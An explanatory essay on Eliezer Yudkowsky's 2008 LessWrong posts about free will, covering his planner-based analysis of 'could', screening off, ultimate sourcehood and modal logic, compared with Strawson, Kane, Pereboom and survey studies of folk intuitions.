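# Eliezer Yudkowsky on free will: "The Ultimate Source", "Passing the Recursive Buck" and "Grasping Slippery Things"

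## What did Yudkowsky try to explain about free will?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI safety researcher. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, his research went more slowly than he wanted, and he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research needed. He did much of that teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson led from November 2006. In early 2009 he moved with his essays to LessWrong, a new community site. *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes the essays as a series of daily posts, originally known as the Sequences, that attracted a large community of readers and writers.

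In *Dissolving the Question*, posted on 8 March 2008, Yudkowsky set free will as a homework problem and gave no answer. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Free will* page, he thought he could leave it as an exercise but later found that he had to write out the whole solution. Much of it appeared that June, including *Possibility and Could-ness* on the 14th and *The Ultimate Source* on the 15th. *The Ultimate Source* is the last post listed as part of the answer on the wiki's *Free will (solution)* page. Yudkowsky then published two follow-ups, *Passing the Recursive Buck* on the 16th and *Grasping Slippery Things* on the 17th.

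The problem of free will is much older than Yudkowsky's posts. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, including people's choices. If it is true, a complete description of the world in 1900, combined with the laws, implies what a given person will order for lunch today. *Incompatibilism* is the view that determinism would rule out free will, while *compatibilism* is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Someone can hold either view without knowing whether the world is deterministic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports no agreement on that question.

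The same entry distinguishes determinism from predictability and fatalism, which people often confuse with it. Laws could fix the future even if no creature inside the world had the computing power to predict it. A fatalist thinks that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, while a determinist can say that they happen because of what people do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) reduces one standard argument for incompatibilism to two premises. The first is that someone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise. The second is that if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise than she actually does. Together they imply that if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will. The argument depends heavily on the word "could", which Yudkowsky analyzed.

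### The homework problem

Yudkowsky wanted to know what in the brain makes people feel that they choose freely. In *Dissolving the Question*, he complains that philosophers, when given a question, try to answer it. They argue for yes or no, though the more careful ones define "free will" first, and some conclude that the notion contradicts itself or has no testable consequences. Yudkowsky allows that such a refutation may be sound, but it doesn't explain the feeling of choosing freely, which people can still have after reading the refutation.

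His model was a smaller puzzle he had worked through the month before. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, he asked why people argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, when both sides agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears it. He answered by sketching two neural networks that sort blue eggs, which he calls "bleggs", from red cubes. In the first, every observable feature (colour, shape, texture and so on) connects directly to every other. In the second, the features connect only to a central unit that stands for the category. The second design is faster and needs fewer connections, so Yudkowsky thinks it is more like a brain. But even after someone has observed every feature of an object, the central unit can still be on or off, and a mind built this way feels that there is still a question about whether the object is *really* a blegg. The argument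 about the tree has the same structure, with the central unit standing for "sound".

Yudkowsky uses "dissolving a question" to mean explaining how the mind produces a confusion, in enough detail that no question seems to remain. He contrasts this with explanations that look similar, such as the proposal that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had a more positive outlook on life and so left more descendants. He calls this proposal bogus, but his objection would hold even if it were true. The proposal offers a reason *why* brains might contain the belief, but gives no hint of *how* a brain generates it, or why the belief takes the particular form it does, with several options that seem open and a self that seems to pick among them.

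Yudkowsky asked his readers to write a "stack trace" of the intuitions behind the free will debate. In programming, a stack trace lists the nested procedures a program was running at a given moment, usually when it crashed. He barred readers from arguing that people have free will or lack it, that it is or is not compatible with determinism, or that the question is ill-posed. He also ruled out evolutionary explanations.

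A day later, in *Righting a Wrong Question*, Yudkowsky suggested starting with the question "Why do I *think* I have free will?" instead of "Why do I have free will?" The reworded question has an answer whether or not free will exists, because a belief is an event in a brain and has causes. His belief that he is wearing socks traces back through his visual cortex, his retina and the light in the room to the socks. A traveller's belief in a desert lake may trace back to a mirage. The method therefore doesn't assume that free will is an illusion. But someone who answers "I believe in it because I have it" still has to explain what sensor in the brain detects free will and how that sensor works.

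However, while socks are easy to recognise at the end of a causal chain, recognising free will there requires some prior idea of what would count as free will. The last step therefore depends on defining the term, which Yudkowsky had set aside. His test for having finished is also not very strict. He writes that a fully dissolved question leaves no lingering dissatisfaction, but he warns that people can believe they are done when they have only refuted a mistake.

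### What "could" means to a planner

Yudkowsky had a practical reason for publishing his own solution that June. He was preparing to write about Friendly AI, his term for AI that would act in humanity's interests, and he expected someone to object that a machine cannot make choices "because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did". This is the standard incompatibilist argument, applied to a computer instead of a person. In *Possibility and Could-ness* he therefore asks readers to explain "could" without using "can", "able", "possible", "choose" or other near-synonyms. This is hard because, although anyone can check whether there are three apples on a table, it is much less clear what they would check to find out whether there could have been four.

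Yudkowsky's own attempt starts from some of the earliest AI programs, which were simple planners. The programmer supplies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. In the version called forward chaining, the program keeps a growing collection of states that it has found a sequence of actions to reach, and it labels each of them "reachable". For example, if a driver in San Jose can get to San Francisco and knows the road from there to Berkeley, then Berkeley is reachable too. If the goal enters the collection, the program has a plan. Yudkowsky calls the actions themselves "primitively reachable", because they must have the label from the start for everything else to inherit it. A planner that didn't count throwing a rock as an available action would never find that way to break a window.

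In a simplified example, a program has to get an office worker home, by bus or on foot, and it has a score for each possible outcome of the trip.

| Action | Rainy evening | Dry evening |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Home at 6:30, dry. Score 8 | Home at 6:30. Score 8 |
| Walk | Home at 7:00, soaked. Score 3 | Home at 7:00, refreshed. Score 9 |

On a rainy evening, the program calculates that if it outputs "bus", the worker gets home dry at 6:30, which scores 8. If it outputs "walk", the worker gets home soaked at 7:00, which scores 3. It returns "bus" because 8 is the higher score. Nothing in the procedure is random, so it returns "bus" every time it runs on the same rainy evening, yet every run includes a calculation about walking. If *s* is the situation, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the outcome of action *a* in that situation, and *U* is the score, the program returns whichever *a* gives the largest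 *U*(*T*(*s*, *a*)), and finding the largest value requires comparing it with the smaller one.

Yudkowsky claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm, a process that compares options and settles on one, that saves effort by going straight to the only answer it will ever give. A program consisting of the single instruction "return bus" would do just as well in the rain, but it would also put the worker on the bus on a dry evening, when walking scores 9. A decision algorithm must work through several possible outputs, and all but one of them are *counterfactual*, meaning that they concern what would happen if the output were different from what it is. Until the run finishes, nothing inside the program marks which output is the real one. More efficient planners do skip branches, but only after working out that those branches cannot win, and that reasoning is itself about the action not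 taken.

The step from programs to people is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky cites no experiments for it. He supposes that the human brain has an instinctive planner that also keeps track of what it can reach. He thinks a person experiences the label "reachable" as the feeling "I can do that", or as being able to go there at any time. In *The Ultimate Source*, he says the feeling of freedom comes from not yet knowing which decision one will make, together with having the options labelled as primitively reachable. LessWrong's current wiki entry on free will defines the term as the sensation of having many choices open.

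People then mistake the label for a feature of the world. Yudkowsky compares this to a coin that has landed under someone's hand. The coin is already heads or tails, and the fifty per cent describes the uncertainty of a person who hasn't looked, but it is easy to start treating it as a property of the coin. He thinks possibility works the same way. No arrangement of particles on the table corresponds to "there could be four apples", and a world containing only apples and tables, with no agents, would have no could-ness.

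### Hearing "the world is deterministic"

A planner also needs a way to mark states as ruled out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a puzzle in which 12 dominoes must cover at least one of three boards, each with 24 free cells. A solver could try placements for hours, but a better method is to colour the cells grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each. Only the third board has equal numbers of the two colours, which rules out every arrangement on the other two. Similarly, an inventor can stop looking for a clever set of gears once a theorem shows that perpetual motion is physically impossible.

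Yudkowsky suggests that when someone hears that physics is deterministic, their brain translates this as "All actions except one are impossible." This conflicts with the brain's planning process, which labels every available action as reachable. The person then has a strong sense of being free to do several things, but also an apparently scientific reason to think that all but one of them are as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

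The translation confuses two kinds of impossibility. No choice of placements will cover the first board, however much the solver wants to cover it. The worker would walk home in the rain if they chose to, but their brain compares the outcomes and will not choose to. Yudkowsky therefore wants "I could achieve X" to be short for "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted". He accepts that, in this sense, a man whose brain would never choose to jump off a cliff could still jump, even though it is physically impossible that he will. Yudkowsky also warns against confusing this sense with another everyday use of "could", which only means that something has some probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" uses "could" in the probabilistic sense, and does not mean "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to".

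Hume, and A. J. Ayer in the twentieth century, had already read "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise, had she wanted to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that this analysis failed decisively, and gives the counterexample of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, so the analysis implies that she was able to. But she could not have wanted to. Yudkowsky's man on the cliff is in much the same position, and Yudkowsky accepts the verdict that the critics find absurd. He may well be right about how things look to Danielle while she is choosing, since her arms work and picking up either puppy is an action that her planner can start from. But that does not answer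 the critics' complaint that she was not free to pick up the blond one.

One reader raised a different worry in the comments, that a deliberating person may be like a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is on autoplay. Another reader replied that the child's efforts have no effect on the game, whereas what a brain does is almost always the cause of what the body does. The bus program supports this reply, because without the comparison the worker would ride home on dry evenings too.

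Yudkowsky had made a similar argument on 6 June in *Thou Art Physics*. He writes that people picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, so that if physics determines everything, nothing is left for the person to determine. In his view, the person is part of physics, and their weighing of options is one of the physical processes that bring about the future. He also goes beyond compatibilism as he defines it, arguing that choice and control *need* a world that is lawful at least in patches, because nobody could plan or bring anything about in utter chaos. He proposes calling this position "Requiredism".

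Yudkowsky gave part of this explanation more than a decade before the blog posts, in *Free will*, a message he sent to a mailing list on 30 January 1997. He argued there that because people talked about free will long before they knew any physics, the idea must come from how they think about causes. By his account, people say that A caused B when B would not have happened without A. Thoughts cause actions in this sense even in a deterministic world, because the actions would not have happened without them. He thought free will and determinism seem to conflict because people imagine an outcome already written in a "Book of God", with their thoughts bent to match it. That picture is closer to fatalism than to determinism, and he rejected it: "The outcome may be pre-written in our brains, but WE are the writing."

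The message explains why determinism looks like an excuse, but it doesn't describe a planner or explain why several futures seem open at once. It also takes a side, claiming that determinism and free will do not conflict and adding a mock "QED". That part of the answer would not have counted under the rules Yudkowsky set for his readers in March 2008.

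## Must a person be the ultimate source of a decision?

Someone can accept Yudkowsky's account of why several options feel open and still doubt that the decision is really their own. If determinism is true, the causes of any decision go back to before the person was born. Yudkowsky takes up this doubt in *The Ultimate Source*, where he asks the reader to imagine standing in front of a burning orphanage. After a long struggle, the thought of a burning child outweighs the fear of fire, and the reader runs in and carries out a toddler. Some philosophers think this is not enough for free will. They also require the rescuer to be the *ultimate source* of the decision, meaning that its causes don't trace back to anything outside the rescuer.

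Suppose the rescuer's parents taught that people should help one another, and the rescuer would have stayed outside without this teaching. Yudkowsky gives three reasons for thinking that the parents still didn't make the decision.

### Upbringing, brain and action

Yudkowsky thinks the parents helped to settle who would be standing in front of the orphanage but didn't control what that person decided. One reason is that a different upbringing would have produced a different person, who would have reached a different decision. This reply depends on a very strict idea of what makes someone the same person. People often say things like "If I had grown up in Paris, I would speak French", and they mean themselves. Yudkowsky's own analysis of "could" also needs a less strict idea, since it depends on what the same rescuer would have done with a different desire. He doesn't explain why a person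 can survive a change of desire but not a change of upbringing.

He also asks the reader to imagine that the parents had acted differently but exactly the same brain had somehow ended up in front of the fire. The same action would have followed. In the language of causal networks, the brain *screens off* the upbringing, which means that someone who already knows the state of the brain can't predict the action any better by learning about the upbringing.

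*P*(action | brain, upbringing) = *P*(action | brain)

Here is a toy version of the chain upbringing → brain → action, with invented numbers and only two kinds of brain.

| Upbringing | Children who get a bold brain | Bold brains that run in | Timid brains that run in | Everyone who runs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught to help | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Not taught to help | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% |

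Upbringing makes a large difference overall, since 74% of one group run in and only 34% of the other. But among people with bold brains, 90% run in whatever their parents taught them. As one reader of Yudkowsky's posts pointed out, this only helps someone who knows what kind of brain they have. People who are unsure of their character can still learn something about it from their upbringing.

The formula alone doesn't distinguish the brain's role from the upbringing's. If each upbringing produced exactly one kind of brain, as it might in a deterministic world, someone who knew the upbringing could predict the action, and knowing the brain too wouldn't improve the prediction. The direction of causation does distinguish them. Changing the brain would change the action even if the upbringing stayed the same, whereas changing the upbringing would not if the brain stayed the same.

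Yudkowsky had defended this causal picture a week earlier in *Timeless Control*. There he contrasts the chain past → present → future with a diagram in which the past causes the present and, separately, the future. He prefers the chain because causes act on their immediate surroundings, and because nobody could compute the future from the past without computing the present first.

His main reason, however, is that no event has a single true cause. An asteroid could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald, so even the absence of such an impact is part of the assassination's causal history. "My decision caused the rescue", "my upbringing caused the rescue" and "natural selection caused the rescue" can all be true. Yudkowsky concludes that the decision is a real cause of the act, but that the act has no sole source. The decision also involved picturing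 this fire and weighing what to do about it, which the earlier causes did not. If the rescuer grew up on superhero comics, for example, the writers of those comics never considered this fire.

Someone might still hope for a decision that the past does not determine. Yudkowsky answers with his argument from *Thou Art Physics* that control requires lawfulness. He adds there that moving the mind out of the brain would not help, because whatever the mind was then made of would determine the future. This is a good argument against finding freedom in chaos. But Yudkowsky only claims that control needs patches of determinism, so a few decisions could still be undetermined in a mostly lawful world.

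### Writing one's own past

Yudkowsky uses a distinction from a paper he remembered but could not find to show how much ultimate sourcehood would require. An author has complete control over a character. Yudkowsky can make Brennan, a character in his fiction, step off a cliff, and he can also decide how brave Brennan is and everything that ever happened to him. Having this kind of control over oneself might not seem enough for free will, because an author's decisions can depend on desires the author did not choose. Yudkowsky made Brennan join a secret society because he wanted to write about that society, and he had not chosen to want that. Someone with *Author\* control* would not have this dependence either, because they would have written their entire existence and past without having been influenced by it.

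Even a time machine would not make a person the ultimate source of a decision. Yudkowsky imagines Jane, who travels back, builds herself out of raw atoms and supervises her own childhood up to the moment she leaves. Jane controls her whole past, but she is already a product of that childhood when she does so. One can also ask why this loop exists, and the answer would presumably lie in the laws of physics, which Jane did not create. The same problem arises for a single decision, because she would make it with beliefs and emotions that came from somewhere.

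The philosopher Galen Strawson reached a similar point with his Basic Argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). People do what they do because of the way they are. To be truly responsible for what they do, they must therefore be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in the relevant mental respects. But then they would have to have chosen to be that way, and that choice would have come from an earlier character, for which they would also have to be responsible. This regress never ends, and it doesn't depend on determinism, because people don't choose a character that arises by chance either. Strawson concludes that nobody is ever truly morally responsible. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can create themselves from nothing, but he does not accept Strawson's main premise, that responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the character behind it.

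In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane tried to stop the regress. On his account, a person has "ultimate responsibility" for an act only if they are also at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. Kane thinks people can meet this condition through occasional "self-forming actions", undetermined choices made when they are torn. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting, and nothing in her past settles which effort will succeed. Either way, she acts for her own reasons, and the choice shapes the character that produces her later, determined acts.

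Kane's businesswoman has a past that influences her, and she is not the only source of what she does, so Yudkowsky's question about believers in ultimate sourcehood, "Do they think they have no past?", does not apply to her. One commenter similarly called the post a straw man, because believers in free will do not claim to have willed their own birth. Kane's theory has a different problem. If two women with identical pasts and motives reach the alley, and one stops while the other walks on, nothing about either of them explains the difference. The theory is coherent, but it is hard to see how its element of chance gives the woman more control than she would have without it.

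Yudkowsky says a philosopher would now conclude either that people lack free will or that free will doesn't require being the ultimate source. He thinks both conclusions skip a step, because the sensation of choosing freely isn't reliable evidence that one is the ultimate source of anything. He sees no reason to interpret the sensation that way and then call it false, and thinks it makes more sense to ask when it occurs. To feel it, a person must have several open options, not yet know which one they will take, believe that nothing will interfere, and be judging the consequences by their own emotions and morals. The sensation is absent in a jail cell, or when a decision is so strongly forced that the person never feels uncertain.

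On this reading, the sensation is usually accurate, though it can mislead someone who is deciding whether to leave a room and doesn't know that the door is locked. Yudkowsky is also willing to say that he has free will when these conditions hold. The conditions work less well as a definition of free will, because a rescuer who runs into a fire without hesitating has no sensation of uncertainty, but few people would say that the rescue was less free.

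### The agent built five seconds ago

The commenter Kip Werking thought the half-remembered paper might be his own draft, *The View from Nowhere Through a Distorted Lens*, which distinguished "actual control" from "novelist control", and Yudkowsky agreed that it probably was. Werking leaned towards thinking that free will does not exist, and he objected that Yudkowsky had defined it as something nobody had ever doubted. He thought people had worried since the Greeks that circumstances outside their control fixed their whole lives before they were born, and that they call whatever would protect them from this "free will". He imagined that an alien, a god or a machine had created a person five seconds ago and implanted a desire to pick up an apple. The person wants the apple and picks it up, so they have all the local control that Yudkowsky asks for. Werking thought almost everyone would find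 this terrifying.

Yudkowsky replied that if the desire were strong enough, the person would never be uncertain and so would not feel free. This reply is weak, since the alien could implant two closely matched desires, and Werking later allowed for some doubt in his own version. Yudkowsky also said that people have good reason to fear an alien more than they fear physics, because an alien is another agent in a far superior position and may have further plans. He placed natural selection somewhere in between, because it gives people impulses that serve ends other than their own but lacks the intelligence to outwit them. Werking thought the cases were similar in the way that matters, because in all of them something other than the person determined the decision.

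Yudkowsky and Werking argued longest about the word "before". Yudkowsky said that a person's destiny is fixed, but not fixed *before* birth. In *Timeless Control* he had described a "Determinator" that writes down at 6:00 what someone will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether a lamp will be on at 7:02, so that the choice makes no difference to the lamp. This picture is much like the "Book of God" he rejected in 1997. He added that a rescue that happened yesterday is now fixed, but nobody concludes that the rescuer had no choice. Werking answered that he only needed the future to *be* fixed, whenever it became so. Yudkowsky replied that the laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one could just as well say that the past is fixed fifty years after a person's birth.

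This reply refutes the idea of a script written in advance, but I doubt that it answers Werking's worry. Yudkowsky needs causation to run from past to future in order to say that the brain matters in a way that the upbringing doesn't. But if causation runs that way, events before a person's birth help cause their decisions, while the child's later survival does not cause the rescue, and Werking can use that asymmetry to support his worry.

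Yudkowsky said that he mainly wanted to save the sensation of freedom, and that moral responsibility was "a question of morality" that would need a different class of arguments. But two days earlier, in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, he had taken a position on it. He describes two slightly different versions of a man named John who agonize outside the orphanage, one of whom runs away while the other saves a toddler. Yudkowsky calls this the essence of moral responsibility, and says that it makes no difference whether physics determined John's choice or an alien planned it. He adds that if an alien had created Lenin knowing that he would enslave millions, Lenin would still be a jerk, and the alien would be a bigger one. He reasons that something can affect a person's responsibility only if it plays a role in that person's brain.

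Yudkowsky supports the principle by asking readers to imagine that, as they face a painful dilemma, someone tells them an alien built them to choose a particular option but doesn't say which. They still have to decide, and the decision is no easier. The thought experiment is convincing about deliberation, but much less so about blame. One commenter distinguished being able to respond to moral reasons from deserving praise or blame, and another complained that Yudkowsky calls the deliberator "duty-bound" without saying where the duty comes from.

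### Can screening off detect manipulation?

Another commenter on the same post objected that Yudkowsky had conflated manipulation with determinism, when even most compatibilists try to distinguish them. Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) contains the best-known argument that compatibilists cannot do so. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum deliberates and then kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, acting in character.

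1. Neuroscientists produce Plum's thoughts from moment to moment by remote control.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason that way.
4. He is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that the remote-controlled Plum is not responsible. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

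Screening off gives the same result for programming, training and ordinary upbringing, because the state of Plum's adult brain on the morning of the murder makes his earlier history irrelevant to a prediction. The remote-controlled Plum is different, because his brain at nine o'clock does not screen off a signal that the neuroscientists send at half past nine. This fits Yudkowsky's proviso that Lenin is to blame only if no "alien mechanism" seized and overrode his decisions. But a phone call at half past nine could also change what an ordinary man does, and not every phone call is manipulation. Plum's brain in the instant before he acts also screens off the neuroscientists' signals. Screening off therefore cannot separate manipulated agents from ordinary ones, because it shows which information is still needed to predict an act, and a designed brain can contain all of it.

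This would not trouble Yudkowsky in the case of the programmed Plum, since he thinks a person's origin is irrelevant. He and Pereboom agree that a designed agent and an ordinary one are either both responsible or both not responsible. They disagree about which, and screening off cannot settle that question.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias propose a better way to tell the cases apart in *Defeating Manipulation Arguments* (2017). They ask which cause would still have produced the act if circumstances had been different. Neuroscientists who want White dead would have adjusted their program if Plum had seemed likely to spare her, whereas the distant past has no aim and would not have adjusted. This matches Yudkowsky's remark that an alien is another player, and suits his case better than screening off does. However, Pereboom had already considered a version in which a machine that formed by chance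 does the neuroscientists' work. He thinks Plum is no more responsible in that version, and if he is right, the manipulators' plans were not what excused Plum.

### What other people mean by free will

Werking called the dispute over what people want from free will an empirical one, and admitted that he had no data. Psychologists and philosophers have since collected plenty. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024) review the research in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* and find that it has not settled the dispute. One of the early experiments they describe, by Nahmias and colleagues, is close to Yudkowsky's question about parents. Students read about a world in which genes and environment completely cause everyone's values. Fred grows up in a selfish family and learns to value money above everything, while his identical twin, Barney, grows up in a kind family and learns to value honesty.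 When Fred did something wrong, 60% of the students said he deserved blame, and when Barney did something right, 64% said he deserved praise.

Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, tested sourcehood on a much larger scale, with 5,268 participants in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Each participant read one of two stories about a murder. One group of 2,381 read about Bill, who lives in a deterministic universe and kills his wife and three children with a bomb. Bill could not have done otherwise and is not the ultimate source of his act. The other 2,887 read about Martin, who decides to kill a friend. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain that they would have used to make him kill if he had decided against it, but they never have to intervene. Martin also lacks an alternative, but the researchers treat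 him as the source of the murder. Participants said whether the killer acted freely, and rated his control, blame and deserved punishment.

Participants generally held the killer responsible in both stories. But American, European and Middle Eastern participants gave higher ratings for freedom, control, blame and punishment when the killer was the ultimate source of the decision. Asian participants paid little attention to whether the killer was the ultimate source. Across cultures, people who did better on a short test of whether they stop to check their first intuition were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will.

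Two features of the design make the effect of sourcehood harder to interpret. The stories differ not only in whether the killer is the source, but also in motive and number of victims. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed a comprehension question, which removed 31% of Bill's readers but only about one in eight of Martin's. Many of Bill's readers had refused to accept that earlier events brought about his decision. The main analysis therefore included 1,645 and 2,525 people, although many of the results, including the key finding, held when the researchers included everyone.

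A study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, which Inarimori and colleagues also describe, had the opposite result. Its participants read about a deterministic universe, but no particular crime, and answered whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible. Most said no: 75% in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe had earlier found the same reversal in a single study, in which 86% denied that responsibility was possible when asked in the abstract, but 72% held a particular murderer fully responsible.

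Anger at the murderer may explain part of this difference. In another of Nichols and Knobe's experiments, 64% of participants held a rapist responsible when his actions were determined, but only 23% held a tax cheat responsible under the same conditions. However, patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion still blamed the killer in a concrete case, and a later meta-analysis found that emotion had only a small effect.

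People may also adjust their view of free will so that they can keep holding others responsible. In an experiment reported in *Forget the Folk*, people who had read an argument for determinism were more likely to say that determinism is compatible with free will than that it isn't. People who had read an argument for indeterminism were more likely to say that the two are incompatible.

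## Do these explanations open the black box or rename it?

People can also look for an ultimate source inside themselves. In *Passing the Recursive Buck*, Yudkowsky's rescuer looks back on the burning orphanage and asks which motive was decisive. Empathy is the obvious candidate, but the rescuer would have let the orphanage burn if a nuclear weapon next door had needed disarming. The rescuer decides that empathy wasn't in control, and neither was fear. Duty feels like something the rescuer could have ignored. Since no motive seems decisive, the rescuer concludes that a self outside the motives looks them over and picks among them.

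This conclusion doesn't follow. If a committee passes a motion by four votes to one, any single member could have switched sides without changing the result, but nobody infers that a sixth member decided it. Yudkowsky compares the rescuer to a hand. In *Hand vs. Fingers*, according to LessWrong's *2008 Articles Summaries*, he had asked whether a hand picks up a cup of water or whether the fingers, thumb and palm do. The hand is real, but it is not an extra part that helps the fingers. Similarly, he thinks the rescuer's choice was the overpowering of fear by empathy and duty, not a separate act that brought it about.

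Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to explain why people are so tempted to believe in an extra self. In it, people can observe their own neurons firing, but only one at a time, and can perhaps alter the one they are watching. No single neuron seems to be in control, and the observer seems to control each neuron in turn. Observers feel separate from all their neurons, even though they have only looked at them one at a time. Yudkowsky has no evidence that introspection on motives works this way, but the example shows that the feeling could arise without an extra self.

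The extra self also needs explaining, including how it decides to go along with empathy and not with fear. Yudkowsky asks whether it is programmed always to be good or rolls a die. Most people never ask these questions, because "I chose it of my own free will" feels like an explanation. He calls such an answer a stop sign. It attributes the choice to a *black box*, something whose effects are known but whose inner workings are not, and discourages people from looking inside.

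Yudkowsky doubts that the rescuer stood outside the fire weighing the merits of empathy against those of fear. But memory is malleable, and a person who keeps asking "How did I choose that?" may start to remember a philosophical debate that never took place. No argument in this debate will seem decisive either, since the person feels they could have ignored any of them. The choice will then seem to need yet another self, which decides which arguments deserve attention.

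Yudkowsky cites no experiments here, but psychologists have observed people inventing reasons for their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many then explained why they had "chosen" the face in their hand, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The study supports the idea that people invent reasons, but not the further claim that they invent whole debates and then a self to judge them.

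"Passing the recursive buck" is Yudkowsky's name for trying to look into a black box, failing, and explaining it with another black box. He thinks this is rarer than stopping at the first box, and asks when anyone last proposed an infinite hierarchy of gods to explain the First Cause. One reader replied that he had heard that explanation fairly recently from Mormons he knew.

The remedy is to find the ordinary structure that produces the ability being explained. Yudkowsky's example is vision. If a little person inside the head has to watch a screen and spot the apples, that person needs another little person inside their own head. The regress ends once someone knows how the visual cortex processes signals from the eye. For instance, some of its cells respond to edges at particular angles, and later stages combine these signals into shapes. The information becomes usable in the neurons themselves,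 so no second visual cortex has to look at the first.

But scientists had to discover those cells. Yudkowsky admits that each black box is its own scientific problem and that there is no "easy, comforting, safe procedure" for looking inside. His advice helps people recognise a fake explanation, but it doesn't give them the real one. His own candidate explanation for free will is the planning algorithm, which is much less detailed than what neuroscientists know about vision.

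### A reader's "realizable" worlds

The next day, in *Grasping Slippery Things*, Yudkowsky criticized in detail a reader's attempt to do better. *Possibility and Could-ness* had challenged readers to explain "could" without using its synonyms, and the reader, Brandon, had written his answer before reading Yudkowsky's. He proposed that "could" refers to the set of "realizable worlds", *A′*, that follow when a set of physical laws, *f*, operates on a starting world, *A*. A driver at a fork who says "I could have turned left" is talking about the worlds in *A′* where they turn left. If the driver adds "or started a nuclear war", they may be mistaken, because *A′* may contain no such world.

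Yudkowsky objected to the word "realizable" because a realizable world is just a world that could come about. The word wasn't on his list of banned words, but he meant to ban the concept. In *Against Modal Logics*, published that August, he calls this kind of failure a "bounce". Someone tries to analyze "could", fails, and instead represents the unexplained concept with a basic symbol surrounded by other symbols, which gives "the illusion of formality".

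Brandon's definition still works in a deterministic world if he deletes "realizable" and just applies the laws to *A* to see what follows. But *A′* then contains only one world, as he noted, so a driver who turned right could not have turned left. The definition now has a clear meaning, but it doesn't explain why both roads seemed open. Brandon also allowed that the laws might include a mechanism of free will, which would give *A′* more members. That passes the buck to physics, since he doesn't say what the mechanism would do.

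Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a burglar alarm. A programmer wants a computer to conclude from the alarm that the house has probably been robbed, unless there has just been an earthquake. A programmer who doesn't know how to do this might draw a box labelled "context-dependent exception applier", connect it to the reasoning module, and believe the design now handles earthquakes.

The real solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen independently on one night in a thousand, and that the alarm rings if, and only if, at least one happens. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 50%. If the computer then learns that there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1%, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm with or without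 a burglary. The exception follows from the arithmetic, so the network needs no separate part for applying exceptions.

### The charge against modal logic

Yudkowsky thinks professional philosophers bounce too, and his main example is *modal logic*, the logic of possibility and necessity. Logicians write □*p* for "*p* is necessarily true" and ◇*p* for "*p* is possibly true". They can define each symbol in terms of the other, since *p* is possible exactly when not-*p* isn't necessary. Yudkowsky thinks such symbols mark where a philosopher's brain uses a process the philosopher doesn't understand. He writes that he has to build an AI out of electrons and can't order "a possible transistor". He argues that if an AI thinks about possibility, it will be because a "possible" label helps it model and manipulate the one actual world.

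He extends the complaint to most of modern philosophy, which he thinks doesn't even try to reduce mental notions to mechanisms. He makes exceptions for a few people, including Daniel Dennett and Gary Drescher, an AI researcher turned philosopher. But he had little basis for judging a whole discipline, since he says he hadn't read much Dennett, had paused in the first chapter of Drescher's book, and mainly looks at philosophy when he wants to explain something to philosophers.

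A modal logician can reply that the symbols are meant to help people work out what follows from what, not to explain what possibility is. In the semantics that Saul Kripke published around 1960, ◇*p* is true at one state if *p* is true at some state *accessible* from it, and the user decides what counts as a state and as access. The states could be the situations that Yudkowsky's own planner considers, and one could count as accessible from another if the planner knows a sequence of actions that leads there. The rule that let his driver reach Berkeley by way of San Francisco then becomes a standard axiom of modal logic, ◇◇*p* → ◇*p*. Engineers use related logics to check whether a program can ever enter a forbidden state, and nothing about those states is mysterious. Yudkowsky is right that the notation doesn't open the black box, but using it doesn't prevent anyone from opening the box.

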